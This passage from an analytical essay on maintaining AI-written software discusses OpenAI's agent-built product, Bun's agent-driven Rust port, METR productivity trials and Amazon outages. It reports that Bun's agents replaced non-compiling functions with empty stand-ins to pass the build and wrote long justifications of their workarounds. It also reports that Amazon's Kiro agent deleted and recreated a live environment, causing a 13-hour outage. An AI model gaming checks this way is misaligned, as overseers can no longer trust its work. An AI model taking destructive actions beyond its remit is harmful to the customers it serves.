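*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Lopopolo does not say what the product does. A team at OpenAI started with an empty repository in late August 2025, at first using Codex with GPT-5. Five months later the product had hundreds of internal users and about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. People at the company used it every day, so the engineers had to keep it working while it changed.

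Three engineers directed Codex for most of this time, and the team later grew to seven. They merged about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long by hand.

The team banned hand-written code. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers had to work out which tool, rule or document it lacked and get Codex to add it. They could review pull requests but did not have to, and agents did most of the reviewing. Some of the product is therefore probably vibe-coded in the strict sense, though by people who knew a lot about software.

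Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, which then spread. At first, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and they could not keep up as the agents' output grew. That fifth is one of the few available figures for the time spent on technical debt in agent-written code, but there is no matching figure for a similar product written by hand.

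Written instructions alone did not solve the problem. The team first tried one long file of instructions, which left the agent less room for the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. Automatic checks confirm that these documents are up to date and properly linked, and a recurring agent task looks for passages that no longer match the code. Ghimire and Damian's study of context files showed how easily documents and code can differ.

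### From a written rule to an automatic check

The team's main design rule divides each business area of the product into six layers: types, configuration, repository, service, runtime and user interface. Code may depend on other layers only in one direction. Lopopolo does not explain what this means in practice, but presumably a screen may use a service but not the other way round. Features that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface.

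In the online shop, this rule would forbid the refund service from reading the tax from the fourth line of the printed invoice, because the invoice belongs to the user interface. An agent might do it anyway because the number is easy to find there. If the rule existed only in a document, the agent might not have read it, and a busy reviewer might miss the violation.

OpenAI's team therefore had Codex write its own linters, which are programs that check code against a set of rules without running it. A linter can detect which other parts of the program each file uses. If the refund service uses the invoice page, the linter reports an error and the change fails its checks. The team writes each error message as a repair instruction, which here might be to get the tax from the tax service. The agent then corrects the code and resubmits the change, perhaps without any person knowing about the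 mistake.

This kind of check catches only dependencies visible in the code. If the agent instead copied the tax rule into the refund service, the check would find no forbidden connection. For such cases, the team wrote "golden principles", one of which is to use shared packages instead of writing new helper functions each time. Background Codex tasks regularly compare the code with these principles, update a quality grade for each part of the product and open small refactoring pull requests. An engineer can review most of these pull requests in less than a minute.

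Parnas wanted an experienced person to review each design before any code existed. At OpenAI, people set boundaries in advance and software enforces them on every change. This takes little human attention per change, but it catches only the kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of. *Harness Engineering*, an article on Martin Fowler's website that discusses OpenAI's approach, argues that such systems should direct human effort where it matters most and need not aim to eliminate it.

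Lopopolo reports that throughput rose as the team grew, so debt had not visibly slowed the project after five months. But this throughput is measured in pull requests, which vary in size and value, and the clean-up tasks add to their number. He gives no figures for faults, model costs or the time a typical feature took at the start and end. He also acknowledges the team does not know how the architecture of a fully agent-written program will hold up over years.

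The team did sometimes act on the idea that code is cheap. When an agent couldn't easily inspect how a public library behaved, the engineers sometimes had Codex write a replacement for the part they needed. One example is a small function that limits how many tasks run at once, with tests covering all its code. But they did not apply this idea to the product as a whole, which they chose to maintain even though few teams have cheaper access to code generation than one inside OpenAI. Lopopolo compares technical debt to a high-interest loan that a team should almost always pay off continuously in small amounts.

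### Moving Bun to another language

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner decided to rewrite all of Bun in Rust. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. He had written the first version by hand in Zig, a language in which programmers must free memory themselves. Bun kept leaking memory, and sometimes crashed because it used memory it had already freed. The Rust compiler rejects many mistakes of this kind.

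In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in Rust, with no time for other fixes or features. He says the rewrite would never have happened without AI. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and saved the result as a guide. Agents then determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he ran the procedure on all 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults and departures from the Zig version, and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

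None of the code worked at first. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, one package at a time, and then began running Bun's existing tests. When the agents went wrong, Sumner usually changed their instructions and let them fix the code. For example, when he asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later both problems had stopped.

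Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same tests could check the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, they make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, 11 days after he started. By then, every test passed on every platform, and the agents had not skipped or deleted any. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

This port was not vibe coding, because Sumner knew the old program and read much of the new code alongside it. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) praises the port as serious engineering for the same reason. But the change added about a million lines, roughly 90,000 a day, so nobody can have read all of it closely.

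Sumner deliberately kept the old design. The Rust code follows the Zig code so closely that, in his view, anyone who understands one will understand the other. In Naur's terms, the team could carry its theory of the program over to the new version. Reusing the design also makes the port weak evidence about agents' ability to design a large program. Jiacai Liu (2026) points out in *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite* that Bun's architecture and data structures were developed in Zig.

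### Regressions and later changes

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions from the port. Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner explains four:

| Zig version | Rust port | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out a necessary step inside an internal check | Left out the check, and the step with it, in release builds | Live reloading failed for some web pages under development |
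| Ignored a stray last byte in text that uses two bytes per unit | Treated the stray byte as a fatal error | Bun crashed |
| Had room for 8.4 million long file names | Kept a placeholder setting that left room for 270,272 | Bun crashed on some large projects |
| Processed colour codes before inserting package names | Processed them afterwards | A stray "r" appeared after some package names |

All the tests had passed before the merge, so none of them covered these cases. The stray byte is the clearest example of undocumented behaviour. Ignoring it was a side effect of how one helper function divided numbers, but some users' programs worked only because the byte was ignored.

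Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, thinks the tests were never good enough to justify the merge. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. His objection has some force, since 19 regressions got past the tests. But the tests only had to show that the new version behaved like the old one, which is easier than finding bugs that both versions share. Kelley also calls the Rust "unreviewed", although agents reviewed it and Sumner read parts of it himself.

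Critics also question how much safety the port gained. Rust lets programmers mark parts of the code as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler cannot check for memory errors, and a close translation of Zig needs many such parts. A week after the merge, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe parts and concluded that most could be removed. In July, Sumner still put the number at about 13,000, covering about 4% of the code. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarises a bug report from May about a function outside the unsafe parts that could leave a reference to memory no longer in use, which Rust is supposed to prevent.

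A commenter in a Zig forum thread, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, concluded that the money spent on the rewrite had left Bun with more technical debt. The commenter argued that a traditional rewrite would have produced code in Rust's normal style, while Bun's team still has to pay for converting its code to that style. Sumner agrees that this work remains and plans to do it gradually.

Prisma, a database company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, had a more favourable experience. In a test that repeatedly read the same stored file, memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 reads with the old version, but peaked at roughly 118 megabytes over 4,096 reads with the port. The port also reconnected to databases after Prisma had paused and resumed a program, which the old version failed to do. Prisma's engineers found the new code easier to contribute to than the old, though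 they thought it still needed review and reworking in pieces small enough for a person to understand. This is useful outside evidence on ease of change, though it is only the engineers' impression.

Sumner gives a memory leak as an example of a problem that became easier to fix in Rust. Each time a program used Bun to package a web project, about 3 megabytes of memory leaked. The team had attempted a fix in Zig but never merged it, partly because they weren't sure that the code released every piece of memory exactly once. Rust can do this automatically. After packaging a project 2,000 times, the Zig version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version used 609.

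The first stable release of the Rust version came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, so the 11 days exclude most of the time before ordinary users could rely on the port. The $165,000 covers only model usage before the merge, not the engineers' pay. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had been using the port since June, which Willison confirmed by inspecting his installation. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 2,900 fixed issues and many new features, although some date from releases before the port. Just over two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) fixed another 202 issues and added support for a newer version of the web's basic protocol. The team could clearly still change Bun after the port, but agents help to find and fix its faults, and nobody has published the effort per change before and after the port.

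### Does cheap rewriting cancel debt?

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, in a comment on Bun that Willison quotes, called Rust expendable. He argued that Bun's team had shown they could move to almost any language in a week or two, so they could use Rust for as long as it helped and then throw it out. The same argument could apply to a program's design. Brian Kihoon Lee (2026), in *What's in a codebase?*, notes that agents make it possible to rewrite a codebase every week, but he questions whether doing so is sensible. For decades, programmers had followed the advice of Joel Spolsky, who called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make.

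In the break-even model, each feature built with AI takes 3% longer than the last, so features 61 to 90 take about 1,400 hours. If a rewrite just before the 61st feature brought the time for that feature back down to 5 hours, the same 30 features would take 238 hours. The owner would save time with any rewrite that took less than about 1,160 hours, including the time spent finding and repairing what it broke. An agent could probably rewrite a small program in far less time.

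The saving is real only if the new program has a better design than the old one and still does everything users need. Bun's case suggests that these two aims conflict. Sumner's agents could check each Rust file against a Zig file because he had kept the old design. The port made a class of memory errors less likely, but it carried over any other faults in the design. Removing entanglement means moving the tax rule from five files into one. The old and new files then no longer match, so reviewers have to rely much more on tests.

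The case for cheap rewriting is therefore most persuasive where tests or an old version define correct behaviour in detail. Carlini's agents had test suites and GCC, and Sumner's had the Zig version and about 60,000 tests. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz lists three conditions for repeating what Sumner did: an extremely thorough test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work.

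Orosz adds that AI speeds up such moves only in well-engineered projects like Bun, but Kelley describes Bun's Zig code as hacks on top of hacks. If Kelley is right, the port partly supports the objection, because good tests allowed the team to move even badly written code. But the owner of an entangled, vibe-coded program may have neither good tests nor anyone who knows the code, and so would find a rewrite hardest to check. An agent could write new tests by recording what the old program does, but those tests would preserve its faults along with its intended behaviour, and someone would have to tell the two apart.

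Where tests are missing, the old code may be the only record of what the program has to do. Lee calls a codebase "the most faithful spec of the product" because it is what users and engineers deal with. An agent might rewrite an online shop from a description such as "customers can request refunds", which leaves out that the tax office wanted the tax on refunds rounded down. If the agent also reads the old code, it will find the rounding but may treat it as a mistake.

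Users can also come to rely on behaviour that really is a mistake. When Bun combines a program's files, it creates some objects that other code can overwrite, although the corresponding objects in standard JavaScript cannot be overwritten. In version 1.4.1, Bun's team added a setting that prevents this but left it off by default until a future release, presumably to give people time to change programs that depend on overwriting. An agent that rewrote this part of Bun from the JavaScript standard could produce more correct code but break those programs immediately.

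Live data makes a failed rewrite harder to reverse. A developer who has trouble with the new version of Bun can usually go back to the old one, because Bun doesn't hold the developer's business records. An online shop, however, has years of orders in its database. Suppose the old program stored prices without tax and the new one stores them with tax. The new program will misread the old orders, and by the time someone notices, the database will contain both kinds of price. The owner can restore the old code in minutes, but that code will misread the new orders. The owner can reduce the risk by first running the new program on a copy of the database and comparing its results with the old program's. This again requires somebody to know which results matter.

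## METR's trials with experienced developers

METR, which ran the study of maintainers' reviews, also tested whether AI helps experienced developers work faster on projects they know well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

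That figure applies to the tools used from February to June 2025, mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

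The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 commits each. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, developers using AI could not appear more productive just by producing more code or splitting work into smaller pieces. Finished changes went through the project's usual review, and the measured time included any corrections made afterward.

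The trial therefore measured how many hours changes took, which few of the other studies did. But it compared two ways of changing programs that people had mostly written by hand, so it did not test how hard AI-written programs are to change.

By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes by hand on average, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the model

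$$\log T = \alpha + \beta A + \delta \log F$$

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast without AI, and *A* is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it did not. For tasks with the same forecast, allowing AI multiplies the time by $e^{\beta}$, which came to 1.19. Without the correction, the difference would have been 34%. METR (2026) later gave a 95% range of 2% to 39% longer, so a slowdown is likely but its size is uncertain.

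### Where the time went

METR's researchers labelled screen recordings of the developers by activity. When AI was allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. In 44 recorded tasks, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time and waiting took about 4%. Together, these would take roughly 15 minutes of a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100. The developers also spent somewhat more of their time idle, and one said he went on Twitter while the AI worked.

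The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and solving it himself. All the developers said they had to modify the AI-written code they accepted, 56% often made major changes, and 75% read every line. This AI-assisted work was very different from vibe coding.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The researchers caution that the sample was too small to test each explanation properly.

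One developer gave the example of a line that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. The developers knew this because they knew what data the code would handle. The model lacked this unwritten knowledge, and the developers found such things hard to explain in a prompt. Another developer said that AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. These reports resemble Naur's account of group B, although METR did not measure how much time developers lost because of the missing knowledge.

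High quality standards help explain why the AI's output needed so much correction, though they were not a separate item among the five. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got a task's main function right but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules. The developers had to supply what was missing, since they all said they submitted only high-quality pull requests. METR later wrote that its study of maintainers' reviews made the slowdown slightly less surprising.

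AI slowed the developers more on familiar kinds of task than on unfamiliar ones, and it could help them with unfamiliar work. One developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another discovered through Cursor that the project already had a helper function for a test.

An unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause the slowdown, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Weak models are also an unlikely cause, since most developers used some of the best available. Lack of practice may have contributed, but developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with Cursor.

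Pull requests may also have been larger when AI was allowed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reanalysed data from ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI allowed, and found that the pull requests with AI allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. The original analysis had found 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, but the difference was not statistically significant. The extra lines could be useful tests or needless repetition, and METR did not track how much work later changes to the code took.

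### Perceived and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists whom Becker and colleagues asked predicted average savings of 39%, and the 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers misjudged AI's average effect by about 40 percentage points, but they could tell where AI was relatively useful. On the tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down. They also forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest.

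Developers complete each task only once, so they can't compare how long the same task takes them with and without AI. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for speed. After the trial, 69% continued to use Cursor, which may be because they found it worthwhile even if it was slower, or because they still believed it was faster.

Large time savings reported in newer surveys therefore call for some caution. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can rise more than value if people use AI for jobs they would otherwise skip. An interactive dashboard, for example,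 might take days to build by hand but matter little to the project, and it adds maintenance work if people keep it.

METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. But subtracting the 2025 error would not correct the 2026 answers, because the tools and the people were different.

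### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they consider its results unreliable. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR reports these changes in completion time with AI:

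| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the newer estimates is statistically significant. The new developers also worked on a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and younger, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the first trial.

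The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them but cuts the other three to one hour each, which reduces the total from 100 hours to 73. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR will measure no effect.

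Other problems added to this one. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken, because they worked on other things while an agent ran.

Some of this had already happened in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described holding back large, open-ended tasks and tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance.

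METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that recent models cause "material acceleration". The measured times alone do not establish this, since both ranges include the possibility of no change. The claim depends on the likely direction of the bias and on what developers told METR. The developers' refusal to work without AI shows how much they expected to gain from it, but the first trial showed that such expectations can be wrong.

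### METR's later estimates

METR (2026) later used an AI judge to estimate how long tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from January 2026 would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The transcripts came from seven METR employees, whose estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. These estimates cover only tasks that the employees chose to give to Claude Code.

In July, Kwa estimated the effect on researchers at Anthropic, where contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If they had previously spent half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a simple economic model gives

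$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times as much research output per person. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, partly because AI-written code may be wordier and people may produce code that is barely useful. He gives the example of a tool that draws a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. For maintainability, the eightfold rise in code matters as much as the output, since even barely useful code needs upkeep if people continue to rely on it.

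In its most recent experiment, METR gave everyone the same task so that participants could not choose which tasks to submit. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for training an existing AI model further. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

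This compares one model with another, not AI with no AI. It shows that better models can save people a lot of time on a well-defined problem but does not update the 19% figure. The goal was also to produce a faster script, not one easy to change later.

METR has also studied whole companies. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Progress in AI models depends on much besides programming, so the estimate does not show how long it takes to change an ordinary program.

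### How professionals plan and check

Experienced developers who use agents tend to supervise them closely. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers work for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience. The observations focused on people who had adopted AI tools because of work requirements, and most of them used Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.

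Eleven of the 13 developers were adding features or otherwise had design decisions to make, and all of them controlled the design. Most wrote the plan themselves, while others revised one drafted by an agent. Two of the plans had at least 70 steps, but the developers using them never had the agent carry out more than six at once. Across all 13, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt.

One developer wanted users to be able to score highlighted notes by hovering over them and pressing a key from 1 to 4. In his prompt, he listed three steps: add the score to the data, make the program respond to the keys, and display the result. He named the existing function that handled key presses, said where the score should appear, and excluded a side panel from the change. He then told the agent to do only the first step, which let him check the data format before the agent built on it. He had made most of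 the design decisions before the agent started writing code.

Nine developers, all working in areas they knew, reviewed every change. Some asked the agent to correct its mistakes, and others edited the code themselves because they found that quicker than explaining. Three others worked outside their expertise and did not necessarily read the code. They tested the running program, watched the agent work, and in two cases rejected extra software packages it tried to install. Huang and colleagues count this approach as control, but it is closer to vibe coding than their title suggests.

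The survey asked which tasks people preferred to do with and without agents. The researchers counted how many respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable:

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| General refactoring | 18 | 3 |
| General debugging | 12 | 8 |
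| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Fitting into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

These counts cover only what respondents mentioned, so the absence of a complaint does not mean that everyone was satisfied. The respondents were GitHub users who had shown an interest in AI tools, which makes their doubts about design more striking. Still, the table describes opinions of 2025 agents. Results on FrontierCode and LibraryDesignBench show that current agents can do some of the work in the lower rows.

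Opinions on planning were less divided than the 13 and 23 suggest. Several people who would not let an agent choose a design liked discussing one with it. One of the observed developers had asked his agent to challenge his proposals. Respondents also reported that agents wrote new code for functions already in core libraries, a problem that Ma and colleagues later measured.

### What expertise contributes

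In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents said their own expertise was critical to using agents well. Huang and colleagues describe in detail how these developers work, but they did not measure whether working this way produces better software. They had no comparison group of inexperienced developers and did not follow the code after the sessions.

Choosing the design is the best-documented contribution of experienced developers in these studies. Half the survey respondents mentioned setting the requirements or design of the architecture themselves. In the online shop, such a developer would tell the agent to put the tax rule in one function before building the checkout and the refund form. This should reduce the work needed for later changes, but neither Huang and colleagues nor METR tested it. In the RecipeFinder experiment, code by advanced Java developers had only a small advantage in Code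 Health, but the task left little room for design decisions.

Spotting a wrong approach early saves the time an agent would spend building on it and the time needed to undo the result. Working one or two steps at a time makes this easier but means more frequent interruptions. Becker and colleagues recorded how often developers rejected suggestions, but not how many rejections prevented a serious mistake. The developer who lost an hour before giving up on AI shows that experts do not always notice a wrong approach in time. An experiment could measure the benefit by planting a bad design decision in an agent's plan and comparing how long experienced and inexperienced developers take to find it.

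The evidence on unstated constraints is somewhat better. METR's developers described specific cases, and AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well. That could be because AI lacked their knowledge, or because experts work so fast on familiar tasks that any tool slows them down. Senior SWE-Bench gives a cleaner comparison, because agents solved most of the tasks they had failed when given hints, and only the information changed. This shows how much the right information can help an agent, but not how often an experienced developer would think to provide it before the agent started work.

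## Review and approval by senior engineers

Companies can also have experienced engineers give final approval to changes that less experienced colleagues make with AI. In March 2026, the press reported that Amazon required such approval after a series of outages, but Amazon denied the report.

### What happened at Amazon

Amazon's website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours in early March, and customers could not check out or see prices. The company blamed a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a 10 March meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI was gone from the note by the time of the meeting,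 and that the Financial Times saw both versions.

Amazon replied in a public statement, which Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates to 11 March. It had already disputed an earlier report about AWS, its cloud computing business. The two sides disagree on three points:

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Outages in the retail business | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a series of incidents | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
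| Approval | Junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes | There is no new approval requirement for engineers using AI |
| AWS | At least two incidents had links to AI coding tools | One minor event occurred, and the report of a second is false |

In the one retail incident that Amazon acknowledges, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems should have limited the damage from such a mistake. According to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, The Register asked about the causes, but Amazon provided no data for an independent analysis, so outsiders can't check its explanation.

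In the AWS incident of December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a service that customers use to calculate their costs. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment the service ran in, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon attributes the incident to badly configured access rights and says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Reports differ on whether Amazon requires senior approval for AI-assisted changes and whether the requirement is new. The Financial Times text says engineers "require" approval, which could describe an existing practice. A version in Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* says they "will now require" it, which announces a new rule. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

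Amazon seems to have tightened its checks in other ways. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers must get two reviews before they deploy a change. As reported, the rule covers any change to those systems, whether or not AI helped, so it would be compatible with Amazon's denial.

If Amazon's account is right, reviewing AI-written code would not have prevented the wiki incident, because no such code was involved. An experienced colleague might have known that the wiki was out of date, the kind of knowledge Naur thought documents could not preserve. But the engineer would have had to ask that colleague before acting on the advice.

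### Who does the extra reviewing?

Approval rules take up time that senior engineers could otherwise spend on the most difficult work. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. The limited preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021 officially supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript, so they compared 1,660 projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022.

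Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code than expected. Their pull requests also needed slightly more rework, with 2.4% more follow-up commits after the first submission. The quarter of developers who had been most active before the preview, whom the researchers call core developers, made 19% fewer commits afterwards but reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits.

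Xu and colleagues conclude that AI helped less experienced people produce code and left experts to check it. They estimate that each core developer reviewed about ten more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews can hardly take as long as 164 commits, so the extra reviewing is unlikely to be the full explanation for the drop in commits. The rise in reviews is also significant only at the 10% level in the main model.

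Part of the pattern may be unrelated to Copilot, because people who have had an unusually busy year tend to be less busy the next, and people who have had a quiet year tend to become busier. Comparing core developers with equally busy developers in the unsupported languages would remove this effect, but the article's equations do not clearly include that comparison. The researchers also could not see who used Copilot, and the 2021 preview was far weaker than the agents of 2026.

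In a more recent study, *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined 22,953 agent-written pull requests that 1,719 people had submitted to open-source projects. They use "vibe coding" to mean directing an agent and validating its code, which is closer to AI-assisted coding, although the data don't show how much anyone checked the code. They split the submitters in half by commits per year of account age.

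Pull requests from the less experienced half changed 1.47 times as many files and received 4.52 times as many review comments. They stayed open 5.16 times as long, and maintainers accepted them 31% less often. One contributor to the error-tracking program Sentry had a working feature for user feedback but struggled to fit it to the project's existing privacy rules. Another, working on a computer-vision project, submitted repeated commits to adjust time limits, probably because they could not reproduce the project's test environment on their own computer.

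Some of the large ratios come from small numbers. For routine chores, the less experienced half received 0.86 comments per pull request and the more experienced half 0.13. A pull request can also stay open for days without anyone working on it, so a fivefold wait does not mean five times as much reviewing. The study has no comparison with pull requests written by hand, and newcomers presumably needed more help before AI as well. It therefore shows that experience still matters, but not that AI made newcomers more of a burden. Its measure of experience would also class a veteran who rarely uses GitHub as a novice.

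### Faros's figures on incidents and churn

The most widely quoted evidence that companies are losing control of review comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). Faros sells a platform that tracks the work of software teams, so it has an interest in showing that companies need better measurement. The report uses two years of data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. These are some of the changes it found as teams moved from low to high use of AI:

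| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | +33.7% |
| Median review time | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Code churn | +861% |

An incident here is an outage, a security event or a system failure, according to *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, a copy of the company's own post. The post interprets the rise in incidents per pull request as a more than threefold rise in the risk from each merged change. But the two incident figures do not fit together easily. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%, the number of pull requests must have changed by a factor of

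$$\frac{1.579}{3.427} \approx 0.46$$

which means that it more than halved. The figures for bugs imply the opposite, a rise of about 20% in pull requests per developer. With 20% more pull requests, the monthly figure would mean about a third more incidents per pull request, not three times as many. Faros may have averaged the ratios of individual teams, in which case a few teams with very few pull requests could have a large effect.

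The churn figure is even easier to misread. Velosa's *AI Writes Most of Your Code Now. That's the Problem* defines churn as the ratio of lines deleted to lines added. A team that used to delete 500 lines for every 10,000 it added would now delete about 4,800. Unlike GitClear's measure of churn, this ratio does not depend on the code's age. If the owner of the online shop replaced five copies of the tax rule with one function, churn would rise. Faros's post acknowledges that the deleted lines may be failed AI code or old code that teams were right to remove, and that the explanation probably varies between companies.

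The numbers have also changed as people repeated them. In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) writes that the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%, but these figures are two separate increases. In June 2025, Faros reported a 9% rise in bugs, in a study summarised by Dubach, and in 2026 it reported a 54% rise.

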